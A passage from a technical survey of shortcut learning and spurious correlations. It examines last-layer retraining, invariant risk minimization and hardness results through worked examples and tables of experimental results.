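Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, which would mean it does more than rebalance the groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural collapse could explain this. In neural collapse, the representations of all training examples of a class shrink towards a single point. The common groups would dominate that point, and the last layer would learn to handle the rare groups only when retrained on new examples.

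They found no good evidence for this. On four datasets, the spread within classes stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. They had also expected the retrained layer to approach the max-margin classifier, but it was still far from that classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.

Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Its worst-group accuracy was also close to that of a whole network trained with the same balance, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

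This supports DFR's premise for these datasets. If the encoder had not learned the core features from unbalanced data, a new last layer could not have matched a network trained on balanced data from the start. However, all of these networks had been pretrained on other data before they were trained on data containing the shortcut.

### Pretraining and perfect shortcuts

On Waterbirds, the pretraining accounts for most of the result. The table shows worst-group accuracy after DFR with three kinds of encoder.

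| Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Trained on the dataset only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

An encoder trained without Waterbirds did almost as well as one that had trained on it, while an encoder trained only on Waterbirds did hardly better than chance. The Waterbirds training set is very small for learning to recognise birds. CelebA has over 30 times as many images, so results on it are better evidence that an encoder can learn core features alongside a shortcut through ordinary training.

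Kirichenko and colleagues ran a harder test without pretraining, on images made of two halves. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut, and the bottom half determines the label. In MNIST-CIFAR, the bottom half is a photograph of a car or a truck. The digits are simple enough that a linear classifier on the raw pixels can tell them apart. When the digit corresponded to the class in the bottom half in 95% or 99% of the training images, retraining the last layer on balanced data brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

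When the two halves of the image always matched, the original network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining its last layer raised this to 99% when the core feature in the bottom half was a handwritten 7 or 9. When the core feature was a car or truck, the retrained network did about as well as a comparison network that had trained only on the top-half digits, without any vehicles. Retraining the comparison network's last layer gave 61.4%.

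Retraining also gave high accuracy on a third version, with a coat or a dress in the bottom half, but the comparison network did about as well, at 92.1%. An encoder trained on digits already detects edges and strokes, which are apparently enough to tell a coat from a dress. High accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the encoder learned the core feature from the correlated data.

### A core feature that a linear fit can't see

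A small example shows what the encoder must provide. Let a and b be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be y = ab. A shortcut s agrees with y in 90% of the training examples. Suppose a linear classifier receives a, b and s directly.

| Data | Least-squares weights on (a, b, s) | Accuracy where s agrees with y | Accuracy where it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | (0, 0, 0.8) | 100% | 0% |
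| Balanced data | (0, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

On the training data, y is uncorrelated with a and with b, and its correlation with s is 0.8, so the classifier relies entirely on the shortcut. Retraining on balanced data removes the shortcut, but y is then uncorrelated with all three inputs, so every weight is zero and the classifier performs at chance. Logistic regression also gives zero weights.

The outcome changes if a hidden layer has computed the right features. Four ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are enough:

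y = ½[ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

If a = b = 1, the first neuron outputs 2 and the others 0, so the sum is 1. If a = 1 and b = −1, only the third neuron is active, and the sum is −1. A last layer that receives these four outputs and s can fit balanced data perfectly with no weight on s. If the hidden neurons respond only to s, no last layer can recover the label on balanced data.

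Some hidden layers lie between these extremes. Xu and colleagues' theorem on random layers suggests that enough neurons with random weights would also make ab linearly decodable. With three inputs, this takes few neurons. But if the input also contains 97 irrelevant entries, each random neuron responds mainly to those, and the last layer would need far more neurons and examples to extract ab.

### Why gradient descent learns the shortcut first

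*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training on this kind of problem. Each input has d entries, all +1 or −1. The product of two entries determines the label, a third entry is the shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and is trained by stochastic gradient descent, with new examples at every step. Glasgow had already proved that such a network learns the product from roughly d examples, up to powers of log d, when there is no shortcut.

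The new theorem covers nearly perfect shortcuts, where s disagrees with y on a share of examples much smaller than 1/log d. As d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where s agrees with y and 0% on the others, after about as many steps as it would need to learn the product without a shortcut.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the network's outputs are close to zero and all examples have about the same influence. Each neuron's weight on s gets a steady push because s correlates with the label by itself. Neither a nor b correlates with the label alone, so their weights start from small random values and grow only in proportion to their own size. Both kinds of weight grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of about √d, ignoring powers of log d.

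In the second phase, the network already classifies examples from the common groups confidently, so they have little influence on further training. The network could still learn ab from the examples where s fails, but there are too few of them.

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) calculates how large this effect is. If a network has learned to make the best use of a shortcut with 90% agreement, it gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that s indicates. Under logistic loss, an example's influence is proportional to the probability given to the wrong label. This probability is 0.1 for 90% of the examples and 0.9 for the other 10%, which averages 0.18. Without a shortcut, an untrained network gives each label a probability of 0.5. The gradient that drives learning of the core feature is therefore 0.18/0.5 = 36% of what it would be without the shortcut. At 99% agreement it is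 4%, and at 100% it is zero.

The theorem covers only the network's own answers, not retraining. But its proof shows that the hidden weights on a and b grow by at most a power of log d from their random starting values. A new last layer would have features little more useful than a random network's, so DFR would probably fail here as it did on cars and trucks.

The situation is more hopeful when the correlation stays constant as d grows, as with the 90% in the example. The proof no longer applies, because the examples where s fails eventually push the weight on s back down, which lets the weights on a and b grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with simulations and with a simplified calculation for one neuron. In the calculation, the core feature grows at a rate of

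2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ),

where λ is the share of examples in which s disagrees with y. The rate is about 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 0.01. The core feature overtakes the shortcut in both cases, but much later in the second.

In a simulation with d = 100 and λ = 0.1, the shortcut grew quickly and the core feature remained suppressed. At large enough values of λ, several neurons began to learn the product after about 500 steps. Qiu and colleagues found that networks given an unlimited supply of new examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement. With limited data, networks that learned the core feature more slowly also performed worse at the end.

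### Separate neurons for core and shortcut

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the neurons that had learned the shortcut kept their weights on s, and other neurons learned the product. Qiu and colleagues had earlier found the same division in networks with 100 hidden neurons, where the core feature was the product of ten entries and the shortcut was the product of four others. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights of the shortcut neurons relative to those of the core neurons.

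If networks generally divide in this way, DFR's task is easy, because it only has to choose between neurons. The evidence from images is less direct. Qiu and colleagues fitted the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, and found that very few neurons had large weights both times. Their main experiments make a division more likely, because the core feature and the shortcut depend on different entries of the input, which they acknowledge may not be true of real data.

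The results for skin images are less clear-cut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. No malignant image has one, so the researchers pasted patches onto some of the malignant images used for retraining and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

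| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17 points, making them the new worst group. Among images without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Retraining mostly made the classifier more likely to answer "malignant", as expected from balancing the classes, since only 12% of the original training images were malignant. Before retraining, pasting a patch onto malignant lesions had hardly affected accuracy, so the shortcut may not have caused most of the errors on malignant lesions.

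After retraining, the classifier did better on images with patches than on images without them, in both classes. Patches would not help a classifier that ignored them. The retrained classifier may instead have learned to distinguish pasted patches, which appear only on malignant lesions, from real ones.

Le and colleagues also found that some neurons responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, as in the simulations. But DFR also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. Changing such a neuron's weight in the last layer can't separate its two responses, although the layer might use other neurons to cancel the response to the patch. These observations come from heat maps of activity, which Le and colleagues warn may not be accurate enough.

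### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

In the examples so far, the core feature determined the label exactly. When it doesn't, DFR's premise can fail, as Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) show in *Freeze then Train*. They distinguish core noise (how far the label departs from what the core features imply) from shortcut noise (how loosely the shortcut follows the label in training).

In their theory, the label is a weighted sum of core variables plus noise with variance C, and in training the shortcut is the label plus noise with variance S. In deployment, only the noise in the shortcut remains. The best predictor for the training data gives the core features a share of

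α = S/(C + S)

and the shortcut the remaining 1 − α. If C is four times S, then α is 0.2. Suppose the representation is a single number containing this mixture, so that retraining can only rescale it. Restoring the core part to full strength means multiplying by 5, and the shortcut's noise then enters with a weight of 5 × 0.8 = 4. If S is four times C, the factor is only 1.25 and the noise has a weight of 0.25. Retraining would choose a compromise between restoring the core part and limiting the noise, but the first case is clearly worse.

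Ye and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with two linear layers. When the core noise is smaller, the error after long training followed by retraining is at most 1 + C/S times the lowest possible error. When the core noise is larger, the error can exceed the lowest possible error by a factor that grows with C/S.

They tested the prediction by flipping labels in Waterbirds to add core noise. The shortcut noise there is 5%. Their baseline retrained only the last layer of an encoder trained solely on ImageNet. With no flipped labels, also training the encoder on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 93.2% to 95.0%. With 10% core noise, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.1% to 87.6%, and it already hurt at 6%, just above the shortcut noise. On CelebA the benefit only shrank, from 2.5 points to 0.5.

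The original Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, because in training the colour matches the label more often than the digit does. Medical labels are also often noisy, and the presence of a chest drain can correlate more strongly with the recorded diagnosis than the visible signs of a collapsed lung do.

The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, protects some features from the labels:

1. Run the training images through a pretrained encoder and find the directions in which the representations vary most, without using labels. Freeze these as part of the new representation, a quarter of it in the main experiments.
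2. Train a copy of the encoder in the ordinary way to supply the rest.
3. Retrain the last layer on balanced data, as in DFR.

With 10% core noise on Waterbirds, the method gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for DFR. With no core noise, it was slightly worse than DFR, at 94.5% compared with 95.0%. The frozen features alone gave 93.1% in the noisy case, so most of the improvement came from preventing the noisy labels from changing the encoder. The method depends on a pretrained encoder that already represents the core feature.

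### How much damage lies below the last layer

Some biases lie mostly in the encoder. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify by texture when an image's texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one that classified only 21.4% of such images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

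Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured the contribution of each part of a network. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on clean data, where the shortcut did not predict the label, and on skewed data, where they replaced 127 of every 128 images with versions in which the shortcut matched the label. They also trained hybrids in which the early layers learned from one kind of data and the later layers from the other. They tested four network designs on each of three datasets, which were Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of small photographs watermarked with a digit.

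One hybrid, with an encoder trained on skewed data and a last layer trained on plenty of clean data, resembles DFR under ideal conditions. Its results imply that a clean last layer recovers between 67% and 88% of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error was 2.1% when the whole network was trained on clean data and 18.2% when it was trained on skewed data. Training only the last layer on clean data would reduce the error from 18.2% to about 7%. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to core features lost from the encoder, mainly in the layers just before the last one.

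The opposite hybrid, with a clean encoder and a last layer trained on skewed data, lost almost nothing on Waterbirds or the watermarked photographs. On CelebA, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 17.5% of the gap, depending on the network. So a good encoder did more to protect against the shortcut than a good last layer did. Kirichenko and colleagues had attributed the problem to the last layer's weights and not to the features, but the weights explain most of it at best.

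The watermark entered the representation in earlier layers than gender did in CelebA, and the position also depended on the network's design, so these experiments don't identify a single layer to repair.

Hermann and colleagues found a related pattern in artificial data with two features. The core feature predicted the label more reliably, but the shortcut was more available, meaning that it was easier for a network to extract from the input. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear neurons made a model rely too much on the shortcut, and greater depth increased the bias. This fits the finding that a last layer on a clean encoder learned little of the shortcut even from skewed data. However, the nonlinear layers are still needed to decode a core feature such as ab.

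## Invariance across environments

Deep feature reweighting needs held-out examples with group labels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, needs only environments that differ in how the shortcut relates to the label.

### One last layer for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a core variable x₁, a target y and a shortcut x₂:

x₁ = noise with variance v,
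y = x₁ + noise with variance v,
x₂ = y + noise with variance 1.

One training environment has v = 10 and another has v = 20. The table gives the least-squares weights for predicting y.

| Inputs | Weights when v = 10 | Weights when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on x₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. The regression on both variables has the lowest training error, but it relies mostly on x₂, which is an effect of y. If something other than y sets x₂ in deployment, this regression's error has no upper limit. Minimising the loss in the worst environment doesn't help, because that amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses, and the regression that minimises any such average also relies mostly on x₂.

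IRM looks for an encoder Φ on which one last layer w is optimal in every environment. If R_e is the expected loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

An encoder that outputs zero for every input also satisfies the constraint, but its high loss rules it out.

Solving this directly is impractical, because checking the constraint means fitting a separate last layer in each environment. Penalising the distance between w and each environment's best last layer doesn't work either. Suppose the encoder outputs (x₁, cx₂). As c shrinks towards zero, least squares compensates with an ever larger weight on cx₂, so the distance doesn't shrink as the encoder approaches the right solution, c = 0. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore penalise a gradient. They also fix w at 1, since the encoder can absorb any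 other last layer, and let Φ output the score itself. The resulting method, IRMv1, minimises

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ(∂R_e(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when scaling every score slightly up or down would not lower the loss in that environment. Under squared error, this happens when the average of Φ² equals the average of Φy. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Their guarantee covers linear encoders and a linear mixing function. The target is a weighted sum of core variables plus noise ε that is independent of them, and the observed vector x, with d entries, is a linear transformation of the core variables and some others. The encoder is a matrix of rank r. If a last layer is optimal in all the training environments, it is also optimal in every other environment, provided that the training environments lie in "linear general position". This requires more than

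d − r + d/r

environments. Also, for every nonzero vector a, the vectors E_e[xxᵀ]a − E_e[xε], one for each environment, must span more than d − r dimensions. In other words, the environments must impose enough constraints that don't follow from one another. Two random halves of one dataset would fail this test. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that almost all sets of covariance matrices pass it, so the number of environments is the more demanding condition. With d = 10 and r = 2, it has to exceed 13.

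In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They tried to prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear encoders but couldn't find a suitable version of general position. (IRM's kind of invariance also doesn't suit every causal graph, as the next section explains.)

### More environments than shortcut dimensions

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculated how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The label y is +1 or −1. The core variables are normally distributed with mean yμ_c, and their distribution is the same in every environment. The m shortcut variables are normally distributed with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², both of which can differ between environments. The core and shortcut variables are independent given the label. The mixing function and the encoder are linear, and each of the E environments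 has unlimited data.

- If E > m, then under mild conditions, every encoder that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero last layer ignores the shortcut.
- If E ≤ m and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some encoder that uses the shortcut also satisfies the constraint. Its loss is strictly lower than that of the best predictor based on core features alone, so IRM prefers it.

The second result can arise, for example, when two shortcut variables each have variance 1 and their means are y(3, 1) in one environment and y(1, 3) in the other. Their sum then has mean 4y and variance 2 in both environments, so the best weight on it is the same in both, and IRM can't distinguish it from a core feature. A classifier that used only the sum would be right 99.8% of the time in these environments, so it could be more accurate than one that used only the core features. In a new environment with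 mean y(−3, −1), it would be wrong 99.8% of the time.

A third training environment with mean y(1, 1) would prevent this. The sum would have mean 2y there, which would halve its best weight, and no other combination of the shortcut variables would have the same best weight in all three environments. In general, each environment adds one equation that a deceptive combination of m shortcut variables must satisfy.

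To test the theorem, Rosenfeld and colleagues generated data with three core and six shortcut variables. The core features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the shortcut almost 100%. With fewer than six training environments, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training when the shortcut's correlation with the label reversed. With more than six, it did much better. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant predictor, but training was unstable and often ended up at the same solution as ordinary training unless they chose λ and the learning rate carefully.

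This may be why two environments are enough on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is a single yes-or-no variable, although those images don't fit the normal model. Most shortcuts are probably more complicated. If chest drains occupy the eight directions that Fel and colleagues penalised, IRM would need X-rays from at least nine suitably different hospitals.

### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

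Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that extra environments may not help when the encoder is nonlinear. They kept the same model of the variables but allowed any mixing function that maps different values of the variables to different observations. They then constructed a predictor that ignores the shortcut on almost all the training data but uses it almost everywhere else. For simplicity, suppose every shortcut variable has variance 1.

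1. Draw a ball around each training mean μ_e and around its mirror image −μ_e, in the space of the m shortcut variables. Each ball has radius √(εm), where ε is a number above 1.
2. If an input's shortcut variables lie inside one of the balls, the encoder outputs the core variables and replaces the shortcut variables with zeros.
3. If they lie outside all the balls, the encoder outputs both the core and the shortcut variables.
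4. The last layer has the weights that ordinary training would give to all these variables.

Inside the balls, the result is exactly the best core-only predictor. Outside them, it is the ordinary predictor that relies on the shortcut.

The balls contain nearly all the training data because a normally distributed point in m dimensions almost always lies about √m standard deviations from its mean. The share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

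p = exp(−m × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With m = 100 and ε = 2, a typical input is 10 standard deviations from its mean and the balls have a radius of 14.1. The bound is exp(−12.5), or about 3.7 in a million. IRMv1's penalty is on the order of p², which is close to zero. On the few inputs outside the balls, the predictor also has a lower loss than one that ignores the shortcut.

Now consider a new environment whose mean is at least (√ε + δ)√m from every training mean and every mirror image. The predictor then uses the shortcut on all but a share

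q = 2E exp(−δ²)/(δ√π)

of the new inputs. With five training environments and δ = 3, the required distance is about 44 standard deviations and q is about 0.0002. If the shortcut's correlation with the label also reverses, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. This last result needs two further assumptions: the ordinary weights on the shortcut must work reasonably well in every training environment, and the reversed shortcut must be strong enough to outweigh the core features.

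The construction works just as well when the mixing function is linear, because only the encoder has to be nonlinear. The earlier guarantee therefore depends on restricting the encoder to linear maps, but image encoders are nonlinear in practice. The same predictor also has a low value under several related objectives, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, so a low IRMv1 penalty doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore the shortcut in a distant environment. But the theorem doesn't show that training produces such a predictor. A network would have to learn where the training environments lie and switch the shortcut on everywhere else. In the example, a training set of 100,000 images would most likely contain no image outside the balls, so the training loss would be the same with or without this switch. The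 network's behavior far from its training data would depend on its architecture and on gradient descent, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### The gap between IRM and its linear version

IRMv1 can also fail in environments that resemble the training data. In IRM's original definition, the last layer can be any function, so the average label for each value of the representation must be the same in every environment. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the scores would lower the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that a representation that relies on a shortcut can meet this weaker condition.

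They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs and a label y that is +1 or −1. The core feature x₁ equals y except in a share α of examples, and α is the same in every environment. The shortcut x₂ equals y except in a share β, which varies between environments. In the first case they studied, α is 0.25 and β is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other, as in the original dataset. IRM and its linear version both find the predictor 0.5x₁ in this case.

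In the second case, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in the test environment. The table gives the predictions when x₁ = 1 and half the mean squared error. (Changing the sign of both inputs changes the sign of the prediction.)

| Method | Prediction, x₂ = 1 | Prediction, x₂ = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
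| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version depends on the shortcut even more than ordinary training does. To see why, let u and v be the predictions in the second and third columns. Rescaling doesn't help in an environment if the average squared prediction equals the average of prediction times label, which here means

u²(0.9 − 0.8β) + v²(0.1 + 0.8β) = u(0.9 − β) + v(β − 0.1).

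Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds for two values of β, it holds for all of them. Environments beyond the first two therefore don't rule out any solutions. Matching the terms that contain β gives either u = v or u + v = 1.25. If u = v, both are 0.8 (or zero), which is IRM's solution. If u + v = 1.25, the remaining terms give 0.96 and 0.29, in either order. The linear version picks whichever of these solutions has the lowest training loss.

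For general α, the same algebra gives the extra solutions only when α is below about 0.146. This explains why the linear version works on the original Colored MNIST, where α is 0.25.

In this example, all three predictors have the same sign as x₁ for every input, so each is right 90% of the time. The shortcut affects only their confidence. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these noise levels. IRMv1 had clearly beaten ordinary training on the original dataset, but here the two had about the same test loss. When the model was selected by its training objective, both methods did about as well as always predicting zero.

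Sampling error is another problem, because invariance is rarely exact in a finite sample. In one test with α = 0.25 and three environments, shifting the noise levels by at most 0.005 left zero as the linear version's only solution. IRMv1 tolerates small deviations if λ is moderate, but there is no established way to choose λ. Kamath and colleagues note that IRMv1's settings in the original experiments were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, which is impossible in a real application.

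In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) repaired the two-input example by adding a penalty on the variance of the losses across environments. This works because IRM's predictor has a loss of 0.18 whatever β is, while the loss of the unwanted solution changes with β. They proved that the combined penalties recover exactly the predictors that satisfy the original IRM definition, for any α between 0 and 1. Because there are now two penalties to balance against the ordinary loss, they also designed an optimiser that adjusts their relative weights during training.

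### When the core feature determines the label

IRM has a different problem when the core features contain all the information the input has about the label. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call such features fully informative. They argue that most datasets labelled by people have them, because someone labelling a photograph of a cow looks at the cow and not at the grass. Waterbirds has such features, but the original Colored MNIST does not, because its colours follow the flipped labels and so contain information about those labels that the digits lack.

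In their simplest case, the core feature is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and the shortcut is also 0 or 1 and usually matches it. Consider a classifier with the score

a × core + b × shortcut − (a + b)/2.

Whenever a is larger than the absolute value of b, the classifier is right on all four combinations of inputs. It therefore has zero error in every training environment, so its last layer is optimal in each one. All these classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint for the error rate, and even infinitely many environments wouldn't rule out any of them.

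This does no harm as long as the shortcut stays 0 or 1. But if a = 1, b = 0.5, and the shortcut has a value of 3 in a new environment, an example with core feature 0 scores 0.75 and gets the wrong label. Only classifiers with b = 0 are safe for every shortcut value.

Ahuja and colleagues proved that in linear classification, no algorithm can guarantee good performance in new environments if the core features there can take values that never occurred in training. Linear regression is easier because a slope estimated from one range of values also applies outside it. In classification, the boundary could lie anywhere in a gap between the training classes, and new examples may fall in that gap.

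When the core features do cover the same range, they propose requiring invariance and also limiting how much information the representation contains. In the example, a score with b = 0 takes two values, while a score that mixes in the shortcut takes more, so the limit favours the core feature. They proved that the combination works for both fully and partially informative features, under their assumptions about which values can occur.

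They also cite a comparison in which IRM did far better than ordinary training on the original Colored MNIST, but no better on a version where the digit fully predicts the label. Deep feature reweighting shows roughly the opposite pattern, since Ye and colleagues found that it performs poorly when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut.

### How different the environments have to be

Linear mixing and a subspace split don't guarantee that anyone can find the core subspace. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, which assumes both, asks what else is necessary. Let d be the dimension of the input space and k that of the invariant subspace, and call an input's projections onto the invariant and spurious subspaces its invariant and spurious parts. Two conditions connect these parts to the environments:

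- The distribution of the label, given the invariant part, is the same in every environment.
- The distribution of the spurious part, given the invariant part, differs between at least two environments.

The number γ measures the size of that difference. Among inputs with the same invariant part, each coordinate of the spurious part has an average in each environment, and the coordinate's gap is its highest average minus its lowest. γ is the root mean square, over all values of the invariant part, of the largest gap among the coordinates.

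In the paper's main model, the spurious part is the label multiplied by a vector μ_e, plus noise. If μ_e is the same in every environment, the environments have identical distributions, so no amount of data can show which part is invariant.

A large γ isn't enough, because one coordinate may vary a lot while others don't vary at all. The paper therefore also requires the differences between the vectors μ_e to span all d − k spurious dimensions. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same number as in the linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

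If the vectors also vary enough in every direction, relative to γ², the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(Eγ²).

The product k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. With fewer than half the threshold number of examples, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice the threshold, the best method's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples per environment. Halving γ quadruples the threshold, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. The constant of proportionality depends on the noise and other properties of the data, so the formula doesn't give a sample size directly.

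Experiments on artificial data support the view that diversity matters. As γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of core coordinates that a method identified correctly rose from 20% to 100%. But the experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the standard setup (d = 20, k = 4) had four environments and the theorem's condition would require 17. They were also easier in one respect, because each coordinate was either entirely core or entirely spurious.

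For real networks, the paper proposes a diagnostic that starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. For each entry of the network's representation, one computes the correlation with the label in each environment and takes the range of these correlations across environments. The diagnostic is the median range over all entries. If it is small, the paper recommends collecting more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones.

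The table compares the diagnostic with worst-group accuracy, in percent, in two versions of each dataset.

| Dataset and version | Diagnostic | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, low diversity | 0.12 | 54 | 61 |
| Colored MNIST, high diversity | 0.45 | 76 | 84 |
| CelebA, low diversity | 0.18 | 76 | 82 |
| CelebA, high diversity | 0.38 | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds, low diversity | 0.22 | 68 | 74 |
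| Waterbirds, high diversity | 0.42 | 84 | 86 |

The diagnostic rises with accuracy, but this is weak evidence that diversity helps IRM. On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant reducing the shortcut's shared correlation with the label from 0.9 to zero. That makes the task easier for any method, and ordinary training improved more than IRM did. On Colored MNIST, γ was zero in the low-diversity version, so IRM had no difference between environments to exploit, yet it still beat ordinary training by 7 points. Something other than invariance must explain that lead, which was only one point larger when γ was 0.8.

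The median is also a risky choice. If a shortcut affects only 100 of a representation's 2,048 entries, the median may be close to zero no matter how much the shortcut varies. The paper's justification assumes that at least half of the spurious coordinates vary substantially.

### When the core features take too long to find

Even if the data identify the core subspace, every polynomial-time algorithm may fail to find it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves this by assuming that another problem is hard. In that problem, the label depends on a long vector only through one weighted sum of its entries, with only a few nonzero weights. The paper assumes that exhaustive search can find the weights from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can.

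The proof turns this into a shortcut problem by adding one coordinate, equal to μ_e times the label plus noise, where μ_e differs between environments. The invariant subspace is then the line along the hidden weights, so k = 1. An algorithm that found this line quickly would also find the weights quickly, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for the argument.

The assumption resembles established conjectures about finding hidden structure in random data, but the paper doesn't derive it from them. It fails in some simple cases, such as when the covariances between the label and the inputs are proportional to the hidden weights, because estimating those covariances quickly reveals the weights. The shortcut in the construction is an added coordinate, which is easy to spot because only its covariance with the label changes between environments. Deleting it leaves the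 original hard problem of predicting the label. The theorem therefore shows that core features can be hard to find, but not that the shortcut makes them harder to find.

In the artificial experiments, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer examples. With four core coordinates among 20, the search had to consider 4,845 subsets. Choosing ten of a ResNet-50's 2,048 entries would mean considering more than 10²⁶ subsets. The experiments didn't use the construction from the proof, so the gap shows only that the fast methods tested were inefficient on these data, and a better fast method may exist.

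The paper also lists cases where fast methods work. In one, each coordinate is either core or spurious, and the correlation with the label is stable across environments for core coordinates but varies noticeably for spurious ones. Checking the coordinates one at a time is then enough, and the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of coordinates.

In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved a hardness result that relies on a more standard assumption, P ≠ NP. In invariant causal prediction, the candidate variables are observed separately, and the task is to choose a subset whose regression weights are the same in every environment. Gu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset has nonzero weights that are the same in two environments.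 If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this in every case.

The proof translates logic puzzles into pairs of covariance matrices, so that a subset with matching weights exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The algorithm receives the exact covariances, so more data wouldn't help. A version of the result still holds when the data determine which variables to keep, apart from irrelevant ones, which means the difficulty doesn't come only from ambiguous cases.

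One of their examples shows how matching weights can mislead. Let y have variance 1, and let the shortcut be x₂ = ty + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and t is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best weight for predicting y from x₂ is t/(t² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments, so a regression on the shortcut looks invariant even though t is four times as large in the second. A third environment with t = 1 would reveal the difference, because the weight there would be 0.5.

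This result also concerns the worst case, and it covers subsets of observed variables, not directions in a network's representation. Gu and colleagues avoid the full search by fitting one regression to the pooled data, with a larger penalty on variables whose inclusion makes the predictions vary more between environments. Computing the penalties takes little time if examining small groups of variables is enough, and under further conditions the method recovers the invariant predictor.

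Users can adjust the strength of the penalty to choose a compromise between the most accurate predictor on the training data and the invariant one. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another, the invariant predictor ignores the grass. Where most cows still stand on grass, it may be less accurate than a predictor that uses the grass.

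## Methods for nonlinear mixing and other causal structures

IRM's original guarantee doesn't cover photographs and image encoders, because the guarantee requires both the mixing function and the encoder to be linear. Without linearity, separating core features from a shortcut requires extra information, such as labels, paired images or interventions. Some researchers question whether IRM enforces the right invariance. Others leave the shortcut in the representation and change how the classifier learns.

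### Why independent samples are not enough

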